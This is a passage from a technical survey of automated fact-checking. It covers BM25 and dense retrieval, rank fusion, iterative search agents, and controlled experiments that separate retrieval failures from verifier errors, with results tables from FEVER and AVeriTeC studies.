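Here N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain t. In a collection of a million passages, a name found in ten of them has an IDF of 11.5, and a word found in 10,000 has an IDF of 4.6.

The constant k₁ limits the effect of repetition, and b lowers the scores of long passages, which match more query words by chance. Common settings are k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4. With these settings, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length adds its IDF to the score. Two occurrences add 1.31 times the IDF, ten add 1.74 times, and no number of occurrences can add more than 1.9 times. In a passage twice the average length, a single occurrence adds only 0.84 times the IDF.

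BM25 needs no training, and it is fast because an index lists the passages that contain each word. But it can't match different words that have the same meaning. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the passage with the answer says "villain". BM25 even treats "founder" and "founded" as different words unless the software reduces them to a common stem.

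### Ranking by learned vectors

Karpukhin and colleagues built a dense retriever from two BERT networks, called encoders. The first turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers, which the program stores in advance. The second turns each question into a list of the same length. The program then multiplies the question's list by each passage's list, number by number, and adds up the products. It ranks the passages by these totals, called dot products, from highest to lowest.

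Training teaches the encoders to give each question a high dot product with the right passage p⁺ and low ones with wrong passages p⁻. The error for a question q is

L = −log( exp(q·p⁺) / [exp(q·p⁺) + Σ exp(q·p⁻)] )

The fraction is the probability that the softmax function assigns to the right passage. As that passage's score rises further above the others, the fraction approaches 1 and the error approaches 0.

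The choice of wrong passages for training matters a great deal. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 questions and used the right passage for each question as a wrong passage for the other 127. This gave 16,384 question-passage pairs from encoding only 128 questions and 128 passages. For each question they also added a passage that BM25 had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. Such a passage shares many words with the question, so the encoders can't pick out the right passage by shared words alone.

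The dense retriever worked well on questions like those it had trained on. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, its first 20 passages contained an answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. A thousand training questions were enough for it to outperform BM25. It did worse than BM25 on only one of five datasets, SQuAD, where it scored 63.2% against 68.8%. SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage, so the questions reuse its words. FEVER's annotators also wrote their claims from Wikipedia sentences, which probably gives BM25 a similar advantage there.

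### Reranking and combining lists

A dense retriever encodes the query and the passage separately, so neither list of numbers reflects the other text. A reranker processes the two together in one network, much as a BERT-type verifier processes a claim with its evidence, and returns a relevance score. It can detect, for instance, that a passage is about the founder of a different company. But it can't run until the query is known. Reranking all of Wikipedia would take about 20 million runs of the network for every query, so systems rerank only a shortlist. Pavlíček and colleagues rerank at most 40 passages in their standard setup.

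A hybrid retriever runs BM25 and dense search side by side and merges their lists. The raw scores are on different scales, so a common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the ranks:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d in the list)

The sum runs over the lists that contain the passage. Suppose each list has 40 entries:

| Passage | Rank in BM25 list | Rank in dense list | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
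| A | 1 | 30 | 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.0275 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1/65 + 1/65 = 0.0308 |
| C | not listed | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.0200 |

B ranks above A because the formula rewards agreement between the lists. C ranks last, even below a passage that came last in both lists. This is a drawback because a good passage that shares no words with the claim will appear only in the dense list. A reranker can move such a passage back up if it is still on the shortlist.

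The alternative is to add the scores themselves with a suitable weight. Karpukhin and colleagues added the BM25 score to 1.1 times the dense score. The combination reached 71.5% on SQuAD, better than either method alone, but 76.6% on Natural Questions, slightly below dense retrieval by itself.

### From BEIR to newer retrievers

A fact checker constantly meets new subjects, so it matters whether a retriever trained on one kind of text works on another. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets, including FEVER, SciFact and a set of climate claims. Most of the neural systems were trained on MS MARCO, a collection of over 500,000 web search queries with matching passages, and received no further training for the new datasets.

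BM25 was a strong baseline, and many dense retrievers did worse than it outside their training domain. A good score on the training domain did not predict a good score elsewhere. On average, rerankers and "late interaction" models performed best, but both required much more computation. Late interaction models store a separate list of numbers for every token and match the query to the passage token by token.

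BM25 succeeded partly because of how people had built the datasets. Annotators often use word-based search to find candidate passages, so relevant passages with different wording may never receive a label, and a dense retriever that finds them gets no credit. When Thakur and colleagues labelled the missing passages in one dataset, on COVID-19 research, scores rose significantly for systems that did not rely on shared words.

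Retrievers have improved since 2021. Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on FEVER claims, once with BM25 and once with Nomic, a newer dense encoder. They used a version of Nomic whose labelled training data left out FEVER. The same reranker then chose up to eight passages from each method's results. The table shows how many claims had a complete set of gold evidence among the chosen passages. FEVER 2.0 is a later dataset of claims that people wrote to mislead fact checkers.

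| Retrieval method | FEVER (66 claims) | FEVER 2.0 (62 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 43 | 43 |
| Dense | 54 | 57 |
| Both, fused | 54 | 55 |

The dense encoder was clearly better than BM25 at finding evidence, even though FEVER's wording may favour BM25. Fusing the two lists brought no further improvement. The comparison covered only one encoder and 128 claims, and Wikipedia is familiar text for most neural networks, so the result is weak evidence about specialised collections such as medical papers. The better evidence also did not reliably improve the verdicts, which were about equally accurate with either method on FEVER.

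### Choosing what to search for

Better ranking does not solve the Acme problem, because ranking methods work from the claim, which does not give the founder's name, Mira. Changing the query can help.

Many systems in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, including the winner, InFact, used a language model to write questions about the claim and then searched with those questions. For the Acme claim, the questions might be "Who founded Acme?" and "Where was the founder of Acme born?" Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that many of the top teams considered generated questions essential for good retrieval.

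AIC CTU's results cast doubt on this. Its system won in 2025 although it searches with the claim itself. It makes up for the single query by reading a lot of text. As Ullrich and Drchal explain, it first finds the 40 passages closest to the claim, each up to 2,048 characters long. It then picks ten by a rule called maximal marginal relevance, which repeatedly takes the passage with the highest value of

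0.75 × (similarity to the claim) − 0.25 × (similarity to the closest passage already chosen)

In an example with invented numbers, one passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the claim and 0.95 to a passage already chosen, so it scores 0.36. Another has a similarity of only 0.70 to the claim but 0.40 to the earlier choices, so it scores 0.43 and is chosen first. Without the second term, copies of the same news story could fill the ten places.

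The text around each passage can help too. In the Acme case, a long article about the company might mention Mira's birthplace a few paragraphs after her name, so one search could find two links of the chain. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* compared retrieving ten single sentences with retrieving ten whole documents. The sentences covered 37% of the facts in the annotators' evidence, and the documents covered 52%. Ten documents hold far more text than ten sentences, so this doesn't show that documents are easier to rank.

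In HUMANE's own system, HerO, a language model writes imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim, and the retriever looks for real documents that resemble them. One AVeriTeC claim is that Sean Connery wrote a letter to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The letter came from a satirical website. An imaginary fact-check would probably use words such as "hoax" or "satire", which appear in the real evidence but not in the claim. False details in the imaginary article can mislead the search, but they don't become evidence because the article is used only as a query.

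The competition results don't show which kind of query is best, because the teams also used different models and amounts of text. Searching the document collections was also easier than searching the open web. The organisers filled the collections by running Google searches based on the annotators' questions and answers, which no working fact checker would have.

### Searching again

The Acme claim calls for a sequence of searches. Once a system finds that Mira founded Acme, it can search for Mira's birthplace, and once it finds that this is Alder, it can search for the country Alder is in. Papelo and two other teams in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition reported that searching in several rounds helped.

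*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the language model decide when to stop searching. The model first sees only the claim. If it is confident, it answers true or false from memory. Otherwise, it writes a Google query, and the program adds the results to the evidence and prompts the model again. After a fixed number of searches, the model must answer.

Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with three earlier systems on 559 claims, mostly taken from chatbot answers. All four systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The costs and times are totals for all the claims, and the last three columns show F1 on the false claims in each dataset.

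| System | Model cost | Search cost | Hours | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | $1.49 | $3.67 | 2.34 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Factcheck-GPT | $1.28 | not given | 4.09 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| SAFE | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.25 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| FIRE | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| FIRE, no search | $0.11 | none | 1.34 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

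FIRE was far cheaper than the other methods and about as accurate. It took about eight seconds per claim, compared with 27 for SAFE, which always runs a fixed number of searches. But much of the saving came from claims the model could judge from memory. With the larger GPT-4o, searching raised F1 on false claims from 0.57 to 0.68 on FacTool-QA but slightly lowered it on the other two datasets. A system that answers from memory also cannot show the reader a source.

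On a separate set of 631 claims, forcing the model to search at least once or twice nearly doubled the search cost without improving accuracy. The model also tended to repeat its queries. Stopping after two nearly identical queries or results in a row cut the search cost from $0.44 to $0.29 with no loss of accuracy.

Relying on the model's confidence to decide when to search is risky. GPT-4o-mini settled most BingCheck claims without searching when it could write out its reasoning first. When Xie and colleagues told it not to write out its reasoning, it searched at least once for most claims. Writing out the reasoning evidently made the model more confident, but this confidence was not always justified. Of 135 errors examined by hand, 16 came from false facts in the model's memory and 30 from insufficient or inaccurate evidence.

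DEFAME, which its developers adapted to make InFact, has a different stopping rule. The model plans searches, summarises the results and chooses a verdict (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, *DEFAME*, 2025). If the verdict is "not enough information", it plans new searches, up to three rounds in all. With GPT-4o, limiting the system to one round lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 47.7% on MOCHEG, a dataset of real claims with text and image evidence, and from 69.7% to 63.3% on a set of recent claims. On a third dataset, where the task was to detect misused images, the difference was only about one point.

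DEFAME's rule can also end the search too early. Braun and colleagues found that the system sometimes labelled a claim "supported" as soon as it retrieved any image that fitted the claim's text, even though the claim contained a different image. The same could happen with the Acme claim if the first search returned a French-born founder of another company called Acme.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a FIRE-style system on real claims. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, a single TF-IDF search gave 38.1% accuracy, and allowing a second search raised this to 47.6%, a gain of six correct verdicts. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.4%, a loss of two. The second search also returned eight passages instead of three, so the AVeriTeC gain may be due to the extra text rather than to a better query. With gold evidence, the same model reached 87.3% on AVeriTeC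 and 70.9% on ClimateCheck, so the second search closed only a small part of the gap on AVeriTeC.

### When web search helps

*Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much searching the web helps compared with not searching. One language model analyses the claim and sends queries to a second, which searches the web and returns a summary. The first model can repeat this any number of times. For a claim comparing oil prices, for example, it looked up the price in June 2008.

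The researchers tested the method on political statements from PolitiFact and on FEVER 2.0. The scores are F1 in per cent, and verdicts on the political statements are reduced to true or false.

| Model | Political: no search | Political: search | FEVER 2.0: no search | FEVER 2.0: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 75.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 58.9 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |

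Searching helped on the political statements but not on FEVER 2.0, where it made GPT-3.5 worse. Tian and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned FEVER's facts, since Wikipedia was very likely part of their training text. But familiarity can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4 gained more from searching than GPT-3.5 did, even though its training text covered the whole period of the political statements and GPT-3.5's covered none of it. GPT-4 may have written better queries or made better use of the results.

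The system used PolitiFact more than any other source, so some of the gain from search could have come from finding published verdicts there. When the researchers blocked the site and used the search engine DuckDuckGo, GPT-4's score fell from 70.3 to 66.9, still well above its score of 58.9 without search. They did not block other fact-checking sites, so the system could still have copied some verdicts.

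Where the system searches also matters. GPT-3.5 scored about 50 on the political statements with a dense index of Wikipedia and 60.3 with a web search that excluded PolitiFact. With no search, it scored 59.3, which is better than with Wikipedia, although the margins of error are wide. Wikipedia rarely covers politicians' recent statements, and irrelevant passages can mislead a model that would otherwise have guessed right.

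Some claims also lack the context that a search needs. Searching helped most when the missing information was a document or other text, but when the speaker or place was missing, some models did much worse with search than without it. Tian and colleagues suspect that the search found information about the wrong place, which replaced the models' usually correct assumption that the claim was about the United States.

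### Practical limits

Dense retrieval needs a lot of storage. Karpukhin and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and represented each with 768 numbers. At four bytes per number, these take up about 65 gigabytes, nearly three times the graphics memory allowed in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. Pavlíček and colleagues counted 55 million passages in the archived web pages for just 100 AVeriTeC claims, more than twice as many as in Wikipedia. Longer passages reduce the number of passages to store, which is one reason AIC CTU made its passages as long as its encoder could process.

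The competition's times per claim leave out much of this work, because AIC CTU and HUMANE had both encoded the document collections beforehand. HUMANE had also used a language model to summarise every document. A system that searches the live web can't prepare pages before it finds them. Its searches also cost money and may return documents that someone planted to deceive it.

Some evidence is out of reach of any ranking method. Braun and colleagues attribute some of DEFAME's errors to material behind paid or restricted access and to facts that appear only in a video. The system also skips sites that forbid automated visits. Even when a page is available, the software may fail to extract its text. Papelo found that extraction had failed for at least one gold document for 297 of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. Dunamu-ml, another 2024 team, improved its results by adding text from PDF files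 and transcripts of YouTube videos.

The AVeriTeC organisers added the annotators' own sources to the document collections, yet many are missing. Pavlíček and colleagues looked for the pages cited for 99 claims and found all of them for only 39 claims and none for 33.

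## Controlled experiments on where errors arise

A fact checker can return a wrong verdict because its retriever missed the evidence or because its verifier misread it. Both count as the same error in an accuracy score, so a developer can't tell from the score whether to improve the retriever or the verifier.

Researchers can separate these causes by giving the verifier gold evidence instead of retrieved passages and measuring how much accuracy rises. They can also give several verifiers the same passages, so that any difference in the verdicts comes from the verifiers, or trace the gold evidence through one system and record whether it gets lost before the search, during it, or after the verifier has read everything it needs.

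The evidence for a FEVER claim is complete when the verifier receives at least one full set of gold sentences, which the FEVER score also requires. Two of the three passages for the Acme claim would be incomplete evidence.

### The Labor Day claim

Pavlíček and colleagues traced evidence this way in the November 2026 study that supplied the Acme example. Their system passes at most eight passages to the verifier, Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The verifier returns a verdict, a short explanation and a rating of each passage as supporting or refuting the claim. A program then checks the reply against validation rules. If the verdict breaks a rule, the program changes it to "not enough information".

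One FEVER claim says that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The system handled it as follows:

1. The retriever found the gold sentence, which says that the holiday honours exactly those contributions.
2. The verifier explained that the claim was refuted and rated the sentence as refuting it.
3. In the verdict field, however, it wrote "supported".
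4. A validation rule requires every "supported" verdict to have at least one passage rated as supporting. There was none, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

The final verdict was wrong even though the search had succeeded and the explanation was right, so another search could not have fixed it. The required format puts the verdict before the explanation, so the model may have committed to a verdict too early, but the researchers did not test this.

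### When the evidence is easy to find

To see how common such errors are, Pavlíček and colleagues made searching almost trivial by building small collections from the gold evidence for 293 claims (100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC). The two Wikipedia collections held 46 and 52 passages. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own collection, containing only the annotators' questions and answers about it.

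A single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the system still got 78 of the 293 verdicts wrong. Its accuracy was 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC.

The most common error was abstention, or returning "not enough information" instead of a decided verdict. The system abstained on 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and the verifier had complete evidence for 33 of them. The verifier itself abstained on 15 of those 33. It gave a different verdict on each of the other 18, but the validation rules overturned it.

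Many of the verifier's own 15 abstentions are defensible. It did not accept that a sentence describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction refutes the claim that it is a horror film, which is reasonable because a film can be both. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news story, and the verifier answered that this gave no information about the event itself. In another case, it did not divide two stated counts to check a percentage. The researchers used the language model Claude to sort these cases by cause, and no independent human readers checked the sorting.

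Removing the validation rules would have corrected only ten of the other 18 verdicts, because the remaining eight were already wrong. Five of those eight followed the Labor Day pattern, and a program that took the verdict from the passage ratings instead of the verdict field would have got all five right.

The table covers every verdict that the rules changed, including those on claims that really did lack evidence.

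| Rule | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage must have the same rating as the verdict | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| For claims about what someone said, the passages must establish speaker, statement and time | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Passages with opposite ratings require a "conflicting evidence" verdict, and vice versa | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The rule about speakers did the most damage, partly because a list of reporting words triggers it. It blocked a verdict on the claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria goes to states, because the program treated "states" as a verb. Together, the rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% from always answering "refuted". They made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims. The errors came partly from a faulty word list, but a developer who looked only at the final verdicts would have blamed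 an overcautious model.

To check whether these problems were limited to one model, the researchers gave ten open models the same fixed passages for all 293 claims. Every model abstained on some of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, with totals ranging from 17 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 82. Most of these abstentions came from the models rather than the rules. Eight of the ten models also produced verdicts that contradicted all their confident passage ratings. The researchers did not trace the gold evidence in this test, so some abstentions may have been justified.

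### When the system searches the full collections

Pavlíček and colleagues then ran the same claims against all of Wikipedia and the full archive of web pages for AVeriTeC. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, small collections (%) | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 |
| Accuracy, full collections (%) | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 |
| Change (points) | −19.0 | −17.2 | −29.0 |

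Retrieval failures mostly do not explain this result on Wikipedia. The verifier received complete evidence for fewer claims (109 instead of 127), but in both conditions the system was right on 101 of the 128 claims with gold evidence.

Nearly all the loss came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14. In the small collections, 39 of these claims had no passage on their subject, which made abstaining easy. Wikipedia has pages on their subjects, and when given those pages, the verifier usually answered "supported" or "refuted". The annotators may have overlooked sentences that justify some of these answers, but nobody checked.

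On AVeriTeC, poor retrieval is a more plausible cause. The next table combines all three datasets and shows, for every wrong verdict on a claim with gold evidence, where that evidence was lost.

| Where the gold evidence was lost | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Found but not among the passages sent to the verifier | 2 | 3 |
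| System failure | 4 | 2 |
| Not lost: the verifier had complete evidence | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

All 37 errors in the first row are AVeriTeC claims for which the archive lacked at least one page the annotators had cited. But missing pages can't explain every error, because correct verdicts still fell from 26 to 13 on the 39 claims with every cited page in the archive. The verifier now worked from web pages instead of the annotators' short answers, and it received all the cited pages for only six claims. Even then it may not have received the right part of each page, since the researchers counted a page as found if the verifier received any passage from it. Some of the 20 errors with "complete" evidence may therefore be retrieval failures.

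Search controllers, which decide whether and what to search for next, did not recover the loss. Two changed accuracy by −2 to +3 points compared with a single search. A third, an agent that chose its own search tools, gained 4.0 points on FEVER and 6.0 on AVeriTeC but lost 5.4 on FEVER 2.0. It needed eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one.

Differences this small may be noise. Rerunning the single-search system changed its accuracy by +4, −5 and +2 points on the three datasets, even though the verifier received an identical request for all but one claim. In a further run designed to reduce this variation, one controller gained one to four points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent did no better than a single search (54.2% accuracy against 55.7%).

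Although the agent searched more, it gave the verifier complete evidence for 85 of the original Wikipedia claims, compared with 109 for a single search. All the controllers used the 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might plan its searches better. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing the system, so the results may not carry over exactly to new claims.

### Larger models, votes and several roles

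If the verifier makes many of the errors, a developer might replace it with a larger model, ask it several times, or have several models check each other. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Instead of searching, every model received the same passages for a claim, usually eight. Some were the annotators' answers about that claim, and the rest were answers written for other claims on similar topics.

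For the vote, the 9-billion-parameter model judged each claim five times with the passages in a different order, and the most common verdict won. The procedure with several roles, which the researchers call a Tribunal, works as follows:

1. Two models separately look for quotations that support or refute the claim. The program tells one to build the strongest case and the other to look for counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
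2. The program discards any quotation that does not appear word for word in the passages.
3. An auditor model reads each remaining quotation without knowing which side proposed it or what it is supposed to show.
4. The program admits a quotation if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no further rule blocks it.
5. It derives the verdict from the admitted quotations. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

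The table shows the main results. "9B" means 9 billion parameters, and a decided verdict is any verdict except "not enough information".

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Share of decided verdicts correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | 3,585 |
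| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B | 156 | 153 | 79% | 16,709 |

The 27B model was right on 30 fewer claims than the 9B model of the same family because it abstained more often. For example, one claim named two men who had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B model answered "supported", as the annotators did. The 27B model answered "not enough information" because nothing linked those names to the event. This stricter reading follows the prompt, which allowed "supported" only if the evidence established the whole claim.

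Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. Of the claims they decided, the 9B model got 153 right and 50 wrong, while the 27B model got 118 right and 28 wrong. The 27B model therefore decided 35 fewer claims correctly and 22 fewer incorrectly. It is the better choice if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good, assuming an abstention does neither. It also decided fewer claims when the researchers removed the annotators' answers, 21 against 43 for the 9B model.

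The result does not show that larger models are worse fact checkers in general. The researchers had developed the prompt with the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine and switched off their written reasoning. About 70% of the claims were labelled with a decided verdict, which penalizes caution. In the earlier test of ten models, a 122-billion-parameter Qwen scored higher than the 9B model on FEVER (84% to 80%) but lower on AVeriTeC (66% to 72%).

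Voting helped a little, by 3.3 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 6.7. It can correct errors that depend on the order of the passages, but not errors the model makes regardless of order. All five readings agreed on 200 of the 300 claims.

On its own, the Tribunal did worse than a single reading, with 153 to 164 correct verdicts across six combinations of models. With the 9B model in every role, it abstained on 132 claims, and a single reading by the same model was right on 63 of those. It also got all 45 claims with conflicting evidence wrong, because it can return that verdict only when it has admitted quotations on both sides.

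Some abstentions came from the Tribunal's own rules. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the shares in the evidence were 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the single models answered "refuted". With the 27B model in every role, both proposers and the auditor agreed, but the claim had no date, and a rule required it to include the period of the comparison. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained on this claim.

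The Tribunal is more useful for correcting a single model. When its verdicts replaced the 9B model's wherever it reached one, the combination was right on 195 claims, one fewer than the vote, and used about 21,000 tokens per claim. Unlike the vote, the Tribunal supports its verdicts with quotations that a reader can inspect, but a real quotation can still be irrelevant. In the test without the annotators' answers, the Tribunal refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The passage it quoted was about React 365, a prank website, and concerned an unrelated news story.

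The choice of auditor mattered most. Two versions of the Tribunal with the same auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models had proposed the quotations. Choosing an auditor from another company did not make its errors more independent. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how far two models' errors coincide with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

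Here two models agree on a claim if both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A value of 0 means that the models' errors coincide only by chance, and 1 means that they make errors on the same claims. The value was 0.78 for the 27B Qwen and Google's Gemma, but only 0.52 for the two sizes of Qwen. A model from another developer is therefore not necessarily an independent check.

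### Long prompts and unopened pages

The experiments so far used short prompts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verifiers can still use gold evidence surrounded by irrelevant text. It placed the evidence at 11 positions in a Wikipedia passage about llamas, in prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The five open models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, chose only between "supported" and "refuted".

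The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three of the models on FEVEROUS, a later dataset related to FEVER. Each range runs from the accuracy at the worst prompt length to the accuracy at the best.

| Model | Claim only | Gold evidence only | Evidence at start | Evidence in middle | Evidence at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62 | 82 | 69–75 | 52–63 | 67–76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 82 | 80–84 | 76–83 | 70–81 |
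| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 82 | 83–84 | 71–83 | 79–82 |

With evidence in the middle of the prompt, the smallest model was about as accurate as with no evidence, or less accurate. The larger models did better here, but not on every dataset. On ClimateFEVER, a set of real climate claims, Llama 3.1 70B was right 83% of the time when given only the claim. With gold evidence four-fifths of the way through the prompt, its accuracy fell to between 44% and 65%.

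Longer prompts generally lowered accuracy, although the Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. This matters for systems such as AIC CTU's, whose 60,000 characters of passages are roughly as long as the longest prompts tested. However, text about llamas is a poor substitute for search results. Real passages may mislead the model more because they resemble the evidence, or help it because several contain the same fact. Newer models may also handle long prompts better.

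A system that searches the web can also find the right page and never open it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied claims that had recently become outdated, such as which club a footballer plays for. Each model received the same fixed list of search results and could open pages from it. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims. In all 14 cases it had opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the results list. When the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt, the model made no such errors.

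Supplying the page did not solve the problem for every model. The much smaller Qwen3 8B still made 8 errors on 49 claims, down from 16 without the page. Walters and colleagues examined similar failures by estimating which answer each layer of the network favoured. In Qwen3 8B, some of the upper layers favoured the new club but the last few favoured the old one, so the page had influenced the network without displacing what it had learned in training.

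### What the gain from gold evidence measures

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports that replacing retrieved passages with gold evidence raises accuracy by 14 to 22 points, and concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Pavlíček and colleagues found that most errors occurred after retrieval. These results are compatible because the gold-evidence test measures how many errors better passages remove, while tracing errors through a small collection shows the ones that remain.

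The study by Pavlíček and colleagues contains both measurements. Its small collections, which come close to supplying gold evidence, raised accuracy by 17 to 29 points over the full collections, a gain similar to that in the other study. With the small collections, 19% of verdicts on FEVER, 26% on FEVER 2.0 and 35% on AVeriTeC were still wrong. A developer with that system would have good reason to work on both the retriever and the verifier.

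The gain from gold evidence also reflects factors other than missing evidence. On the Wikipedia claims, almost all of the gain came from removing related passages that had led the verifier to wrongly judge claims supported or refuted. On AVeriTeC, the gold evidence consists of the annotators' answers, which can state a fact-checker's conclusion outright and are easier to use than the pages they came from.

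Gold evidence does not always give the highest score. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested one model on a related task, judging the risk of bias in medical studies. The model was right 61.4% of the time with only the passages that experts had marked, and 64.2% of the time with its usual method, which gave it more of the text. This was a single run, but it suggests that passages sufficient for an expert may leave out context that a model needs.

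The gain from gold evidence depends heavily on how bad the retrieved passages were. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, gold evidence raised accuracy on 63 AVeriTeC claims by 49 points over a simple word-based search. But the model, Claude Opus 4.8 from 2026, was right on 81.0% of these claims with no evidence. Most of the 49 points therefore came from removing poor passages, and only about six from adding good ones.

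## The argument that the needed evidence is often missing

A better retriever or verifier helps only if there is evidence to find. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that for many new false claims there is none yet. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Automatic fact checking is meant to refute new false claims, which nobody has checked yet.
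2. Automatic systems refute a claim by finding trustworthy text that contradicts it.
3. For many false claims, no such text exists until a fact-checker writes it.
4. Research datasets hide this problem. Either their false claims are artificial, or their evidence includes information from a finished fact-check, or it is too weak to justify the verdict.
5. A system that scores well on artificial claims or leaked evidence may therefore fail on the day a real claim appears.

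They conclude that a realistic test needs evidence that is both sufficient and unleaked. The evidence must be enough to justify the verdict to a human reader, and it must contain nothing that became available only after someone had verified the claim.

### A claim that nothing contradicts

One false claim from the pandemic was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. A system checking this claim on the day it appeared would probably find no article refuting it, because news outlets would probably report such a plan if it existed, but nobody would yet have had a reason to write that vaccine production will not kill sharks. The retriever may find a page explaining that squalene, an oil, comes from sharks, but that page is accurate and, if anything, seems to support the claim. The right verdict on this evidence is "not enough information", which the competition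 systems rarely gave when they should have.

The fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding the reason behind it, a false assumption that COVID-19 vaccines use squalene. A list of vaccine ingredients could show that the assumption is false, but the claim doesn't mention squalene, so only a reader who knows where the claim came from can use the list to refute it. Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge the source guarantee, meaning an assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's own reason for the claim. Journalists get it from context, such as the original post and its links, while most automated systems receive little more than the claim's text.

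A large language model might guess the connection with squalene from general knowledge, a possibility the 2022 argument leaves out. But if the guess were wrong, the system would refute an argument that nobody had made.

### How fact-checkers refute false claims

To find out how common such cases are, Glockner and colleagues read PolitiFact and Snopes articles on 100 false claims. They set aside 25 that text-based systems could not handle, such as claims about images, and sorted the rest by the main reason for refuting them.

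| Main ground for refuting the claim | Claims | Needs the claimant's source? |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's source or reasoning does not support it | 35 | yes |
| The claimant's source is not credible | 14 | yes |
| Evidence contradicts the claim itself | 20 | no |
| No trustworthy evidence supports it | 5 | no |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | no |

A claim that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts was based on a misreading of a piece of tax legislation. The legislation does not explicitly rule out spying, so it refutes the claim only once we know that the claimant relied on it. A claim that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin came from a satirical article. Another claim was that 90% of rural women in Morocco were illiterate. There were no comparable official statistics to check it against, and the fact-checkers rejected it because it relied on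 a decade-old document from the US aid agency.

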